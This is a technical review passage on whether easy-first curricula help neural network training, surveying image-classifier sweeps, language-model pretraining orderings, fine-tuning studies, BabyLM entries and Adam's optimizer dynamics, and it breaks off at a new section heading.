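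Seeds that learn skills at different times may still learn them in the same order, because a slow seed may be late for every skill. But Baherwani and colleagues also found a task on which the order itself varied. Their network had to output 16 bits, each depending on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. It learned these rules abruptly, in an order that differed between seeds. Every rule combines the same number of bits, so none is obviously easier to learn.

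### Are easy-first curricula redundant?

These findings suggest a reason not to expect much from easy-first curricula. A network trained on shuffled data already learns easy examples before hard ones, and a curriculum imposes the same order. The network should therefore pass through the same states, perhaps faster, and reach the same solution.

Some evidence supports this. Hacohen and colleagues built a curriculum from the order in which networks learn examples and saw no apparent benefit, though they give no figures. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018) shows that sampling easy examples more often at first speeds up convergence in linear regression. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) finds that a curriculum gives no benefit under standard training in one of the settings it analyses. But *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*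 also suggests that easy examples may help a network escape a poor minimum when the loss has several. In its experiments with deep networks, the curriculum sped up early learning in every case and improved accuracy on new data in the harder tasks.

The argument depends on networks sharing a natural learning order. They share one on photographs, at least within the same family of networks, but not on the 16 rules. A curriculum that introduced those rules one at a time could therefore set an order that would otherwise depend on the random seed. Artificial tasks like this are common in studies of mechanism because researchers know the correct computation.

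Even where networks share a learning order, presenting examples in that order is different from learning them in that order from shuffled data. In shuffled training, hard examples change the weights from the first batches, long before the network gets them right. An easy-first curriculum removes that early influence. In Elman's exclusive-or experiment, a network trained without one of the patterns learned "or" instead, and it could not adjust when the pattern was added. With shuffled data, a network might also get that pattern right last, but the pattern would have been moving the weights away from "or" throughout training.

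A shared order of examples also doesn't imply shared features. In a set of ship photographs, the easy ones might show a clear hull and plenty of water, while the hard ones show little of either. A network that recognises hulls and one that recognises water would both learn the easy photographs first, but they would classify a ship in dry dock differently. When Hacohen and colleagues tested their 27 ResNet-50 networks on images unlike the training set, the networks' predictions agreed less as the images became more unusual, though always more than random guesses would.

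Conversely, a curriculum can have a route effect, changing the learning order without changing the final solution. If a linear regression has a single best solution, gradient descent will reach it after any early curriculum, given enough training on the full data and a suitable learning rate. Wu and colleagues' anti-curriculum may be another example, since it changed the learning order most but made almost no difference to accuracy in runs of standard length. However, similar accuracy doesn't confirm that the solutions were the same.

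## Curricula compared across 25,000 image classifiers

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out which curricula, if any, beat shuffled training. They compared accuracies, so their results are direct evidence about speed and final performance but only indirect evidence about mechanism.

### 180 pacing functions in three orders

The main experiment trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each network trained on 45,000 images in batches of 128, and another 5,000 were used for validation. A full-length run took 35,200 steps, or 100 epochs of shuffled training.

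The pacing functions came from six families, and two numbers set the shape within each family. The first, b, is the share of the images available at the start. The second, a, is the share of training that passes before all the images are available. With N images and T steps, the linear function is

g(t) = Nb + N(1 − b) × t/(aT)

until it reaches N. The root and quadratic functions replace t/(aT) with its square root or its square, and the step function stays at Nb until step aT, then jumps to N. The table shows how many images each family makes available when a = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

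| Step | 0 | 7,040 | 14,080 | 21,120 | 28,160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 9,000 | 40,000 | 42,500 | 44,000 | 45,000 |
| Root | 9,000 | 27,000 | 34,500 | 40,200 | 45,000 |
| Linear | 9,000 | 18,000 | 27,000 | 36,000 | 45,000 |
| Quadratic | 9,000 | 11,300 | 18,000 | 29,300 | 45,000 |
| Exponential | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,200 | 12,000 | 45,000 |
| Step | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 45,000 |

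Six values of a and five of b give 30 functions per family, or 180 in all. Some barely differ from shuffled training, because with a = 0.01 all the images are available after 352 steps. Others never use all the data. With a = 1.6, training ends before all the images become available, and the step function never adds images to its starting set. At the smallest b, 0.0025, that set has about 112 images, too few to fill one batch.

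Wu and colleagues ran every pacing function in three orders (easy first, hard first and random) with three seeds, which makes 1,620 runs per image set. Six difficulty scores had ranked the images similarly, so they used only one. It was based on how reliably networks predicted an image's label when they had never trained on that image. They also kept the classes balanced as the training set grew, because an easy-first curriculum could otherwise have started with too many images from the easiest classes.

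### A fair opponent for the best of 180 curricula

Anyone who tries 180 curricula and reports the best will find an apparent winner even if none of them works. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The mean of three runs then has a standard deviation of 0.17 points, and the highest of 180 such means lies about 0.47 points above the true average by chance.

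To allow for this, Wu and colleagues trained 540 networks on shuffled data and calculated three baselines from them. The last column shows how far above the true average each baseline is expected to be in the example.

| Baseline | Calculation | Expected height |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 1 | Mean of all 540 runs | 0 |
| Standard 2 | Best mean among 180 groups of three | 0.47 points |
| Standard 3 | Mean of the three best runs | 0.84 points |

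Standard 1 is too easy to beat, because the curricula get 180 tries and shuffled training gets none. Standard 3 is too hard to beat, because it uses the three luckiest runs out of 540, while each curriculum's score is the average of all three of its seeds. Standard 2 gives both sides 180 tries and averages three runs for each try.

Even this baseline slightly favours shuffled training, because the pacing functions that discard most of the data have no chance of winning. If only 60 of the 180 could win, their best mean would be about 0.40 points above the average by luck, compared with 0.47 for shuffled training. The comparison can also miss small gains, since a curriculum with a true gain of 0.3 points would typically score below the luckiest shuffled group. A null result against Standard 2 therefore makes gains unlikely only if they are large relative to the variation between seeds. Rerunning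 the winning curriculum with new seeds would remove the luck of selection, and its new mean could then be compared fairly with the mean of all 540 shuffled runs.

It is also a little unclear what made those 540 runs differ. The appendix lists only three seeds for standard training. If all the runs reused those seeds, runs with the same seed differed only through hardware rounding. The baseline would then be fair only if rounding spreads the results about as much as changing the seed does.

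### No significant gain at full length

After 35,200 steps, many pacing functions in all three orders beat Standard 1, but none did significantly better than shuffled training once the baseline was adjusted for the size of the search. The three orders also performed similarly. Random curricula produced the best three-seed mean on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100.

Wu and colleagues conclude that any marginal benefit comes entirely from the changing size of the training set. The random curriculum does just as well without the difficulty scores, which supports the part of their conclusion that rules out a benefit from ordering by difficulty. This result doesn't show that a growing training set helps, since no arm had a significant gain. On CIFAR-100, they also tried starting with all the images and gradually discarding some, and this didn't help either.

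Wu and colleagues again found no significant gain on FOOD101, a set of larger photographs of food with 75,000 training images. They again ran all 180 pacing functions in three orders with three seeds, for 29,600 steps.

### Gains on short budgets

When training on the CIFAR images was cut to 17,600 steps (50 epochs), curricula were still no better than shuffled training. At 1,760 steps (5 epochs) and 352 steps (1 epoch), easy-first training beat shuffled training, with the larger gain at 352, while hard-first training brought no benefit. Random curricula also consistently beat shuffled training at 352 steps. In a shorter sweep on FOOD101, with 72 pacing functions and 1,480 steps (5 epochs), easy-first training again did better than hard-first, random and shuffled training. Easy-first training also helped in full-length runs when many labels were wrong.

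The gain faded on longer budgets, which fits a speed effect. But the random curriculum also succeeded at 352 steps, so some of the gain came from training on a smaller set, whatever its difficulty. Many of the best pacing functions on short budgets kept the training set small for much of the run. With the step function at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, for example, 352 steps of easy-first training use each of the 9,000 easiest images about four times and leave out about four-fifths of the other 36,000. Shuffled training uses every image about once in the same number of steps.

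The random curriculum controls for this repetition, but not for which images are repeated. The advantage of easy-first over random training could therefore come from drawing easy images more often rather than earlier.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a network can learn only some of the images in a short run, and that an easy-first curriculum spends its steps on those. This explanation fits either a speed effect or a mechanism effect. Wu's team recalculated the difficulty scores with networks trained for 30, 5 and 1 epochs. After 30 epochs, many images had a loss near zero, but with less training, more images scored as hard.

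The short runs are not early snapshots of the long ones, because each budget had its own learning-rate schedule:

ε(t) = 0.05 × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to zero at step T. At step 1,760, it is zero in a five-epoch run but still 0.099 in a full-length run. The short runs may have stopped before converging, so they can't show whether the gap would have closed with more training. The schedule also weakens the influence of images introduced late. With the step function above, the harder images first appear when the rate has fallen below 0.01.

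### Why Hacohen and Weinshall found a gain

Hacohen and Weinshall had reported in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* that easy-first training learned faster and reached higher final accuracy. Their main test used a network with eight convolutional layers and 2,500 training images of five small mammals from CIFAR-100. They ran the main conditions 50 times, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the result. The random curriculum performed about as well as shuffled training, which suggests the gain came from the difficulty scores. They also found gains on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets and on seven kinds of cat from ImageNet. The gains were smaller with a larger VGG network, and those tests had only three runs per condition.

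An unfair search doesn't easily explain these results, because Hacohen and Weinshall tried about as many combinations of settings for shuffled training as for the curricula. For the VGG network on CIFAR-10, they also repeated shuffled training as many times as their search had run the curriculum and kept the best result, much as in Standard 2.

The learning rate is a more promising explanation for the disagreement. A small starting set acts somewhat like a higher learning rate, so Hacohen and Weinshall tuned the rate separately for each condition. They had criticised *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* for omitting this step, since a poorly chosen rate might have produced the reported gain. In one variant of their main test, they kept the rate that suited shuffled training, and the curriculum's gain shrank. A slightly lower rate restored it. Wu and colleagues used the same rate schedule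 in every arm, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat in the curriculum arms.

Network size and task difficulty may also matter. Hacohen and Weinshall saw larger gains on harder tasks. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* reported the same pattern, and similar results with small networks and with strong regularization, which limits what a network can fit. The small-mammal test used a much smaller network and far less data than a ResNet-50 trained on 45,000 images.

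The source of the difficulty scores probably matters less. Hacohen and Weinshall took most of their scores from a network trained on ImageNet, which brought in outside knowledge, but scores from a network trained on the same images worked about as well. The two studies differ in architecture, tuning and data augmentation, so it is unclear from them how much each difference contributed.

Hacohen and Weinshall also suggest something closer to a mechanism effect, that an easy-first curriculum steers the weights towards different local minima. They took a network trained on shuffled data and calculated the average gradient on the 250 easiest images under each of three sets of difficulty scores. The three gradients were similar to one another but far from the gradient on random images. However, the measurement shows only that easy images would push this one network in a different direction at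 one point, and later batches can undo that push.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, repeated the comparison on a small scale with a new difficulty score. An image counts as hard if a trained network gives the right class a low probability and puts most of the rest on a few wrong classes, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. They divided CIFAR-10 into five parts of 10,000 images and added one part every 20 epochs. Some runs used a single learning-rate decay across all of training, and others restarted the decay whenever new images were added. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent.

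| Network and learning rate | Shuffled | Random curriculum | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, single decay | 89.20 | 84.44 | 86.13 | 79.94 |
| ResNet-18, restarts | 88.30 | 87.30 | 87.53 | 86.43 |
| VGG-16, single decay | 89.57 | 88.05 | 87.86 | 87.18 |
| VGG-16, restarts | 89.48 | 89.01 | 88.75 | 88.64 |

No curriculum beat shuffled training. If an epoch means one pass through the images available at that stage, the curriculum runs took only 60% as many steps as the shuffled runs, which may partly explain their deficits. The three curriculum arms can be compared fairly with one another, but the apparent effect of order among them depends heavily on the learning rate. On ResNet-18, restarts cut the gap between easy-first and hard-first training from 6.2 points to 1.1. The table has no measure of spread between seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean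 little.

Kommalage and colleagues are more optimistic about training on less data. At the end of the first stage, easy-first training reached 69.81%, against 61.13% for the random curriculum. But one network had trained only on the easiest fifth of the images and the other only on a random fifth. Neither had yet trained on a sequence of stages, so the comparison measures the choice of data. By the end of training, the easy-first lead was at most 1.7 points, and on VGG-16 the random curriculum was slightly ahead.

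*Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) adds the control that Wu and colleagues lacked. One arm moved gradually from easy examples to hard ones. A second drew the same total number of examples from each difficulty level, but in a constant mixture. Across 20 combinations of task and difficulty measure, with three seeds each, the constant mixture did not produce the easy-first arm's gains on hard examples, so total exposure to each difficulty level can't explain those gains. Hard-first training often did harm. In language-model pretraining, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) similarly found that training on an ordered subset of the data beat training on the same subset shuffled.

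The results in *Curriculum Learning as Transport* come from a medium training budget, so they don't establish a lasting difference. Recency may also have affected the results. Hard-first training shifted performance towards easy examples and away from hard ones, as one would expect if each network did best on the examples it was trained on last.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

The full-length sweep makes it unlikely that curricula in this setting change the solution in a way that noticeably raises accuracy on ordinary test images. It doesn't test for mechanism effects that leave accuracy unchanged.

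Accuracy is also the usual measure elsewhere in the field. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that surveys describe the benefits of curricula in terms of accuracy and sample efficiency. It also notes that curricula can reduce variation between seeds, which a comparison of the best mean scores could miss.

The sweep's design would suit a test of mechanism well. Researchers could rerun part of it with the public code, save each network's answers and compare error consistency within and between arms. With three runs of one curriculum and 540 independent shuffled runs, a permutation test would have more than 26 million possible splits, enough to detect a clear difference even after correcting for hundreds of curricula.

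Wu and colleagues advise caution about applying their conclusions to other tasks and training regimes. With limited computing resources, they chose to test many orderings and pacing functions rather than a wider variety of tasks and model sizes, and all their data sets contain photographs.

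## Data order in language-model training

In their full-length runs, Wu and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same photographs for 100 epochs. Large language models usually make a single pass through their training text, because new text is plentiful and repeating old text is less efficient. Single-pass training removes one problem from experiments on data order but creates others.

### One pass through the text

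In the image experiments, the pacing function added harder examples to a pool, and the easy ones stayed in it. In a single sorted pass, the network trains on each text exactly once, as it would in a single pass in any other order. Differences in how often each text was used therefore can't explain a difference between the final networks.

Sorted and shuffled runs that make a single pass over the same data still differ in exposure before the end. Halfway through, a sorted run has trained on all of the easier half and none of the harder half, while a shuffled run has trained on half of each. The network also sees each text only once, so it has one chance to learn from a late text, at whatever learning rate applies by then. There is no long final stretch of shuffled training in which the effects of the last stage could fade.

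The usual tests for a speed effect are also harder to apply. Training the slower run for more steps requires either new text or a second pass, and both change the experiment. Training loss is almost as good as test loss in a shuffled single pass, because each batch is new to the network, but in a sorted pass it also varies with the difficulty of the text.

### Three ways to sort 300 billion tokens

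In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained language models from the Pythia family, which also includes PolyPythias, at six sizes from 14 million to 1 billion weights. The longest runs used 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Every run used the same sequences of 2,048 tokens, so only their order differed.

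They compared a shuffle with three orderings, each of which sorted the sequences from a low score to a high one. One score was the average age at which people learn the words in the sequence. Another was the average frequency of its words. The third, verb variation, was

number of different verbs / √(total number of verbs).

A sequence with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 4 for verb variation, and a page of markup without verbs scores 0. At 1 billion weights, Elgaar and Amiri could run only the shuffle and the verb-variation ordering.

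All three scores rose with the loss of trained Pythia models on the same text, with correlations of 0.76 for verb variation, 0.73 for word frequency and 0.62 for age. Low-scoring text was therefore easier for the models to predict, though not always easy in the way a teacher would mean. The frequency ordering starts with rare words because source code contains many of them and is easy to predict. The high end of the verb-variation ordering includes vocabulary lists of Spanish verbs.

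Sorting also changes when the network trains on each source. The frequency ordering puts more code from GitHub early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages late. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that their experiments can't separate difficulty from source. They suggest sorting within each source, which would keep the mixture of sources constant.

### What the hidden Markov model found

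Elgaar and Amiri compared the course of training using a hidden Markov model, which explains a series of measurements by a few unobserved states. For example, a model might explain a patient's hourly temperature and pulse by three stages of an illness. Each state has typical values for the measurements, and the model gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The fitting procedure starts with a guess at these values and probabilities, works out which state each measurement probably belongs to, updates the guess, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

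Here the measurements were 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size, variance and the average singular value of the weight matrices (a measure of how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs). Elgaar and Amiri fitted one model to the 14-million-weight runs from all four orderings. They tried 1 to 20 states and compared them on two standard criteria that balance good fit against a penalty for extra states. Five states scored best on both.

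All four orderings shared one map of states and transitions, but they spent different amounts of time in each state. The frequency ordering stayed longer in the second phase, and the other two curricula stayed longer in the third. A made-up example with ten checkpoints shows the pattern:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
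| Curriculum run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Under the equation C(t) = S(f(t)), this is a speed effect on the chosen measurements, with the curriculum run falling behind in the second phase and catching up later. But the result is weak evidence about mechanism, because some increasing f will match any two runs that pass through the same states in the same order, however much they differ within each state. Only a skipped, added or reordered state would show up as a route effect.

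Elgaar and Amiri argue that qualitatively different trajectories would have produced different transitions for each ordering. That holds only for differences large enough to change 14 averages over the whole network. A network that had learned "or" instead of exclusive-or, for example, might have weights of much the same size and variance. All the runs also shared an optimizer and a learning-rate schedule, which affect the size of the weights regardless of the training text. Applying the same fitted model to networks trained on very different material, such as text with its words scrambled, would be a useful check. If those networks passed through the same five phases, the phases would be no evidence that the different orderings led to similar learning.

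The small number of runs also limits the evidence. Elgaar and Amiri trained three seeds per ordering at 14 and 31 million weights but only one at the larger sizes. With three runs per arm, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, so even the differences in time spent per phase are tentative. The shared phases are evidence that training follows the same broad course under each ordering in the smallest model, but it remains unclear whether the mechanism is also the same.

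### Gradient noise and the output layer

The orderings differed more clearly on two measures of stability. The gradient noise scale compares how much the gradient varies between batches with the gradient they share:

noise scale = total variance of the batch gradients / squared length of the average gradient

If the variances add up to 12 and the average gradient has length 2, the noise scale is 3. Shuffled training tended to have noisier gradients in models with 14 to 70 million weights, especially late in training. In models with 160 and 410 million weights, the difference was smaller and less consistent.

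Elgaar and Amiri relate this to a standard result for bowl-shaped losses, that noisier gradients keep the weights further from the best solution. A curriculum could help by postponing the noisiest text, but this explains the late part of training poorly, because the sorted runs have reached that text by then. Sorting also puts similar texts side by side, so their gradients may agree more. If the batches used to measure noise came from the current part of the sorted text, the lower noise would partly reflect the text rather than the network.

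The other measure concerns the output layer, which turns the network's last internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a small network, this state has too few dimensions to represent every pattern of scores the language calls for. Late in training, the layer can saturate, with a few directions dominating the rest. To track this, Elgaar and Amiri divided each of the layer's r singular values by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and calculated

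singular entropy = Σ pᵢ log(r pᵢ).

It is 0 when all directions are equally strong. With four directions, it is 0.45 if their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 1.39 if only one direction is left.

In models of up to 160 million weights, singular entropy rose sharply late in shuffled training but stayed lower under all three curricula. The shuffled runs' loss also improved at first and then got worse. The orderings hardly differed at 410 million weights, and at 1 billion they also differed less than in the small models.

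Orderings that looked alike at 10 to 60 billion tokens had separated by 300 billion, which is the reverse of what happens when a short budget makes a faster run look better. A mechanism effect could explain this, but so could a speed effect. If the curricula only delay saturation, a curriculum run at 300 billion tokens would resemble a shuffled run at an earlier point, before its output layer deteriorated. Continuing both runs on the same new text would show whether the curriculum run saturates later.

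### The reversed order and the grammar tests

Elgaar and Amiri also trained a 31-million-parameter model on the data in descending order of verb variation. For most of training, its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower than that of the model trained in ascending order, and the curriculum's late advantage disappeared. Direction therefore seems to matter for accuracy, but recency could explain the difference, because the descending run ended on markup, lists and code, while the ascending run ended on text with varied verbs, which is closer to what most of the benchmarks test.

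The reversed run's singular entropy rose earlier and higher than the ascending run's but ended well below the shuffled run's. Sorting in either direction reduced saturation, so an easy-first order can't fully explain the reduction. Some of the benefit may come from grouping similar text.

BLiMP is a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, on pairs that test questions and clauses with a missing object, and on pairs that test phrases such as "at least two".

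| Weights | Missing object, shuffled | Missing object, verb variation | "At least", shuffled | "At least", word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 42.4 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 35.5 |
| 31M | 55.5 | 74.2 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| 70M | 63.9 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 43.8 |
| 160M | 75.0 | 76.2 | 95.3 | 80.5 |
| 410M | 83.7 | 82.2 | 85.6 | 89.1 |

The verb-variation ordering gained 12 to 19 points on missing objects at the three smallest model sizes and nothing at the largest. The harm from the frequency ordering was more erratic, at 26 points, then almost nothing, then 32. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because the orderings differed on them, so some of the gaps are probably luck. The gains on missing objects are the study's best candidate for a mechanism effect, but it is still unclear whether they are one. The ordering had just given the network its most verb-rich text, and the advantage might fade after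 some shuffled training.

### Sorted text as a warm-up

*Beyond Random Sampling* tested training on a curriculum first and then on shuffled data. The study, presented at EACL in March 2026, covers more than 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. Most runs used 10 billion tokens of web text and a constant learning rate. The six difficulty scores included text length, a readability formula, vocabulary diversity and how much the text can be compressed.

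Its main result is that curricula needed 18 to 45% fewer steps to reach the shuffled run's performance, measured as average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The 45% comes from a run that reached 99.5% of the shuffled run's best score. The largest saving for fully matching that score was about 42%. When the text was strictly sorted, most curricula led early, up to about 4 billion tokens, and then the gap narrowed. This looks like a speed effect, although average accuracy alone can't rule out a route effect.

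A curriculum run that peaks early has not yet seen the hardest text, so its lead may come from better data. To check this, the researchers took the text that three curriculum runs had used before their best checkpoints, shuffled it and trained new networks on it. These networks beat the ordinary shuffled baseline, so the choice of text helped, but they did worse than the networks that saw the same text in curriculum order.

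Because the control equalises exposure, the experiment is one of the better tests of order in language-model training. But the ordered runs still had an advantage, because their cut-off was the checkpoint where they happened to score best and because they finished on the hardest part of the selected text. The experiment therefore supports an effect of order but doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

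The warm-up experiments come closer to testing that. Networks trained on 10 billion sorted tokens and then on 10 billion new, shuffled ones. When the first stage was sorted by lexical diversity, they ended 3.5% above a network trained only on shuffled text if the second stage started from the best curriculum checkpoint, and 2.6% above it if the second stage started from the last checkpoint. The gain was 2.0% in a model with 3 billion weights. When the researchers extended the smaller model's run to 100 billion tokens, it still led by about 3.1 percentage points.

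If the warm-up had only given the model a head start, its lead would probably have shrunk more. Suppose accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the warm-up is worth 10 billion extra tokens. The lead is then proportional to log(30/20) after 20 billion tokens and log(110/100) after 100 billion, so a lead of 3.5 points should fall to about 0.8. A lead that stays near 3 points suggests that the warm-up changed the network in a lasting way.

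I would still call the warm-up result undecided, though it is a stronger candidate for a mechanism effect than the step savings. The 100-billion-token run started from a best checkpoint, so its warm-up left out the hardest text, and no control run warmed up on the same selection in shuffled order before continuing training. The researchers repeated six of their strongest curriculum settings twice more, and the gains held on average, but they didn't repeat the long run. The benchmarks were also hard for such small models. A 0.5-billion-weight model averaged about 47% and scored 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%. Nobody has yet tested whether the warmed-up networks compute their answers differently.

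*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) varied the order of the text within a warm-up. After 2.5 billion tokens, the best and worst of three orders differed by only 0.4% in overall perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The order that was best overall was the worst on web text. In a separate pair of 100-billion-token runs, the run with the curriculum led in every late evaluation. The small effect of reordering suggests that the choice of warm-up material may matter more than its order, so it is unclear whether order caused the lasting lead.

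*ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two 7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens, one on shuffled text and the other on a curriculum. The curriculum model needed 0.81 bits per byte to encode code, against 1.99 for the shuffled model, but did slightly worse on three general benchmarks. The curriculum sorted only ordinary prose by difficulty, leaving code and mathematics shuffled, and the curriculum run also excluded garbled documents. The largest gain therefore came on material that the curriculum had not sorted, so it is unclear here too whether ordering by difficulty caused the gain.

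### Fine-tuning on mathematics

Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small data set, so it is closer to the image experiments. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models of 4 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 math problems for three epochs. They sorted the problems by ten measures of difficulty, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

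One study of data order draws a distinction much like the one between speed and mechanism. Ordering data by measures of the model's own uncertainty, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the next token, changed how fast the loss fell but led to a similar final loss. Ordering by measures of success changed the final loss. These measures included p, the share of repeated attempts at a problem that the model got right, and p(1 − p), which is highest for problems it solves half the time.

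The evidence for this distinction is a plot of training loss over 100 steps. With the reported batch settings and all eight of the team's GPUs, 100 steps cover at most 12,800 problems, less than one of the three epochs. The runs had therefore not converged, and at step 100 each was training on a different part of the difficulty range. A lower loss may only reflect easier problems, so the plot can't establish either a speed effect or a mechanism effect.

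The accuracy results have a similar weakness. On Mistral, one of the three models, 18 of the 20 fully sorted orderings beat the shuffled run on ASDiv, a set of simple word problems. On the harder MATH set, none beat it and 19 did worse. All 20 comparisons used the same shuffled run, so this pattern could come from sorting in almost any direction, or from one shuffled network that happened to be weak on ASDiv and strong on MATH. Jia and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds, and each test had only 512 problems, so it remains unclear whether sorting caused the accuracy differences.

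### When hard problems preserve easy skills

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation of why curricula help on some tasks and fail on others. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on problems of difficulty i. A small training step on problems of difficulty j changes the loss on difficulty i by about −ε gᵢ·gⱼ, where the dot product is large if the two gradients point the same way. Dividing by the effect of training on difficulty i directly gives

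relative transfer = (gᵢ·gⱼ) / (gᵢ·gᵢ).

If the easy gradient is (2, 1) and the hard one is (1, 1), the easy gradient's dot product is 3 with the hard gradient and 5 with itself, so a step on hard problems helps performance on easy ones 60% as much as a step on easy problems would. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, training on hard problems makes performance on easy ones worse.

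Ding and Ye fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on sudoku, arithmetic word problems and programming. They compared an easy-first curriculum, random order, and a mixed schedule that replaced half of each curriculum stage with random problems.

| Task | Curriculum | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Word problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

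Transfer from the hardest problems to easier ones was strong on sudoku and much weaker on the other tasks. Training that ended on hard sudokus therefore kept improving performance on easier ones, while ending on hard programming problems did less to maintain easier skills. This pattern fits the ranking of the schedules, but it comes from only three tasks. The programming and word-problem tests also had only 200 items each, so the gap between random order and the curriculum in programming is about five problems.

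In this explanation, the network forgets easy skills at the end of training, and that forgetting could be reversible. If a short period of shuffled training restored the skills, the curriculum would have had at most a route effect. Ding and Ye didn't test this, so it's unclear whether the final differences are more than a route effect. Their method, which measures transfer every 25 steps and adjusts the mixture, had the best score on all three tasks. It changes how often the network trains on each difficulty level as well as when, so its gains can't be attributed to order alone.

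### BabyLM

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition since 2023, asks entrants to train language models on at most 10 or 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. Many entrants have tried curricula inspired by child development. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that orderings designed by hand have not improved performance consistently, while orderings based on a model's own responses have had substantial effects.

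*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports the largest gain. It sorted text by a score derived from how examples affect a model during training, and this order beat random order by over 10 percentage points. A gain that large is unlikely to be noise, but benchmark scores after a fixed amount of training can't show whether the curriculum sped up learning or led the model to a different solution.

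Two entries to the 2025 competition show how easily the effects of other changes can be confused with those of data order. In *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*, Güven, Rogers and Van Der Goot (2025) found that some curricula helped with tests based on human reading. But their main improvement came from using only the sentences they could classify by syntax, which is an effect of data selection and falls outside the three categories of order effect. In *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method*, Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed chose examples by how improbable they were under the model and beat the official baseline on several tasks. They also searched for better tokenizer and batch sizes, so the comparison with the baseline does not isolate the contribution of order.

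The 2026 competition requires entrants to save intermediate checkpoints, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). Researchers could use these checkpoints to compare curriculum and shuffled entries at the same loss, if the entries share an architecture and a training set.

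## Effects of learning rate, optimizer and data weighting that look like effects of order

Reordering examples can change the size of the training steps or the total weight some examples receive. It also determines which examples the network trains on while the learning rate is still high. Each of these effects can make a curriculum run differ from a shuffled one for reasons that have little to do with easy examples preparing the network for hard ones.

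### Adam's two running averages

Plain gradient descent multiplies the slope of the loss by the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also divides it by a measure of its recent size. For each weight, Adam keeps one running average of the slope g and another of its square:

m(t) = β₁ m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g(t)

v(t) = β₂ v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g(t)²

Both averages start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct the bias toward zero. It then changes the weight by −ε × m/√v, where ε is the learning rate and m and v are the corrected averages. With the default β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first average mostly reflects about the last 10 steps and the second about the last 1,000.

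If the slope stays constant, m/√v is 1, whatever the slope's size. If the slope keeps growing, m rises sooner than √v and the steps get larger. Suppose the slope is 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2, and so on up to 100 at step 100. By then m is about 91 and √v about 59, so the update is about 1.5 times what a constant slope would give. If the slope then levels off at 100, the ratio falls to 1.2 by step 200 and 1.02 by step 1,000. If the slope instead shrank from 100 to 1 over the first 100 steps, the ratio at step 100 would be only 0.17.

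Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) argue in *Curriculum Learning with Adam* that curricula can cause trends in gradient size. When they fine-tuned a language model, they found that common difficulty scores, such as sentence length and loss, were related to gradient size. If easy examples have small gradients, easy-first training makes the gradients grow and hard-first training makes them shrink, while a random order causes no trend. When the learning rate is too low, Adam alone could then make easy-first training the fastest and hard-first training the slowest, with random order in between. One would expect the same ranking if difficulty itself mattered, so comparison with a random curriculum can't distinguish the two explanations.

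Setting β₁ equal to β₂ removes the boost, because the ratio is then the average of a set of slopes divided by their root mean square, which can't exceed 1. With both set to 0.99, the rising slope gives a ratio of 0.9 at step 100. The boost is also small when the second average has a short memory. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used β₂ = 0.95 for a model with 1.9 billion weights, which would give a ratio of only 1.09 in the same example.

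### A curriculum that worked without its data

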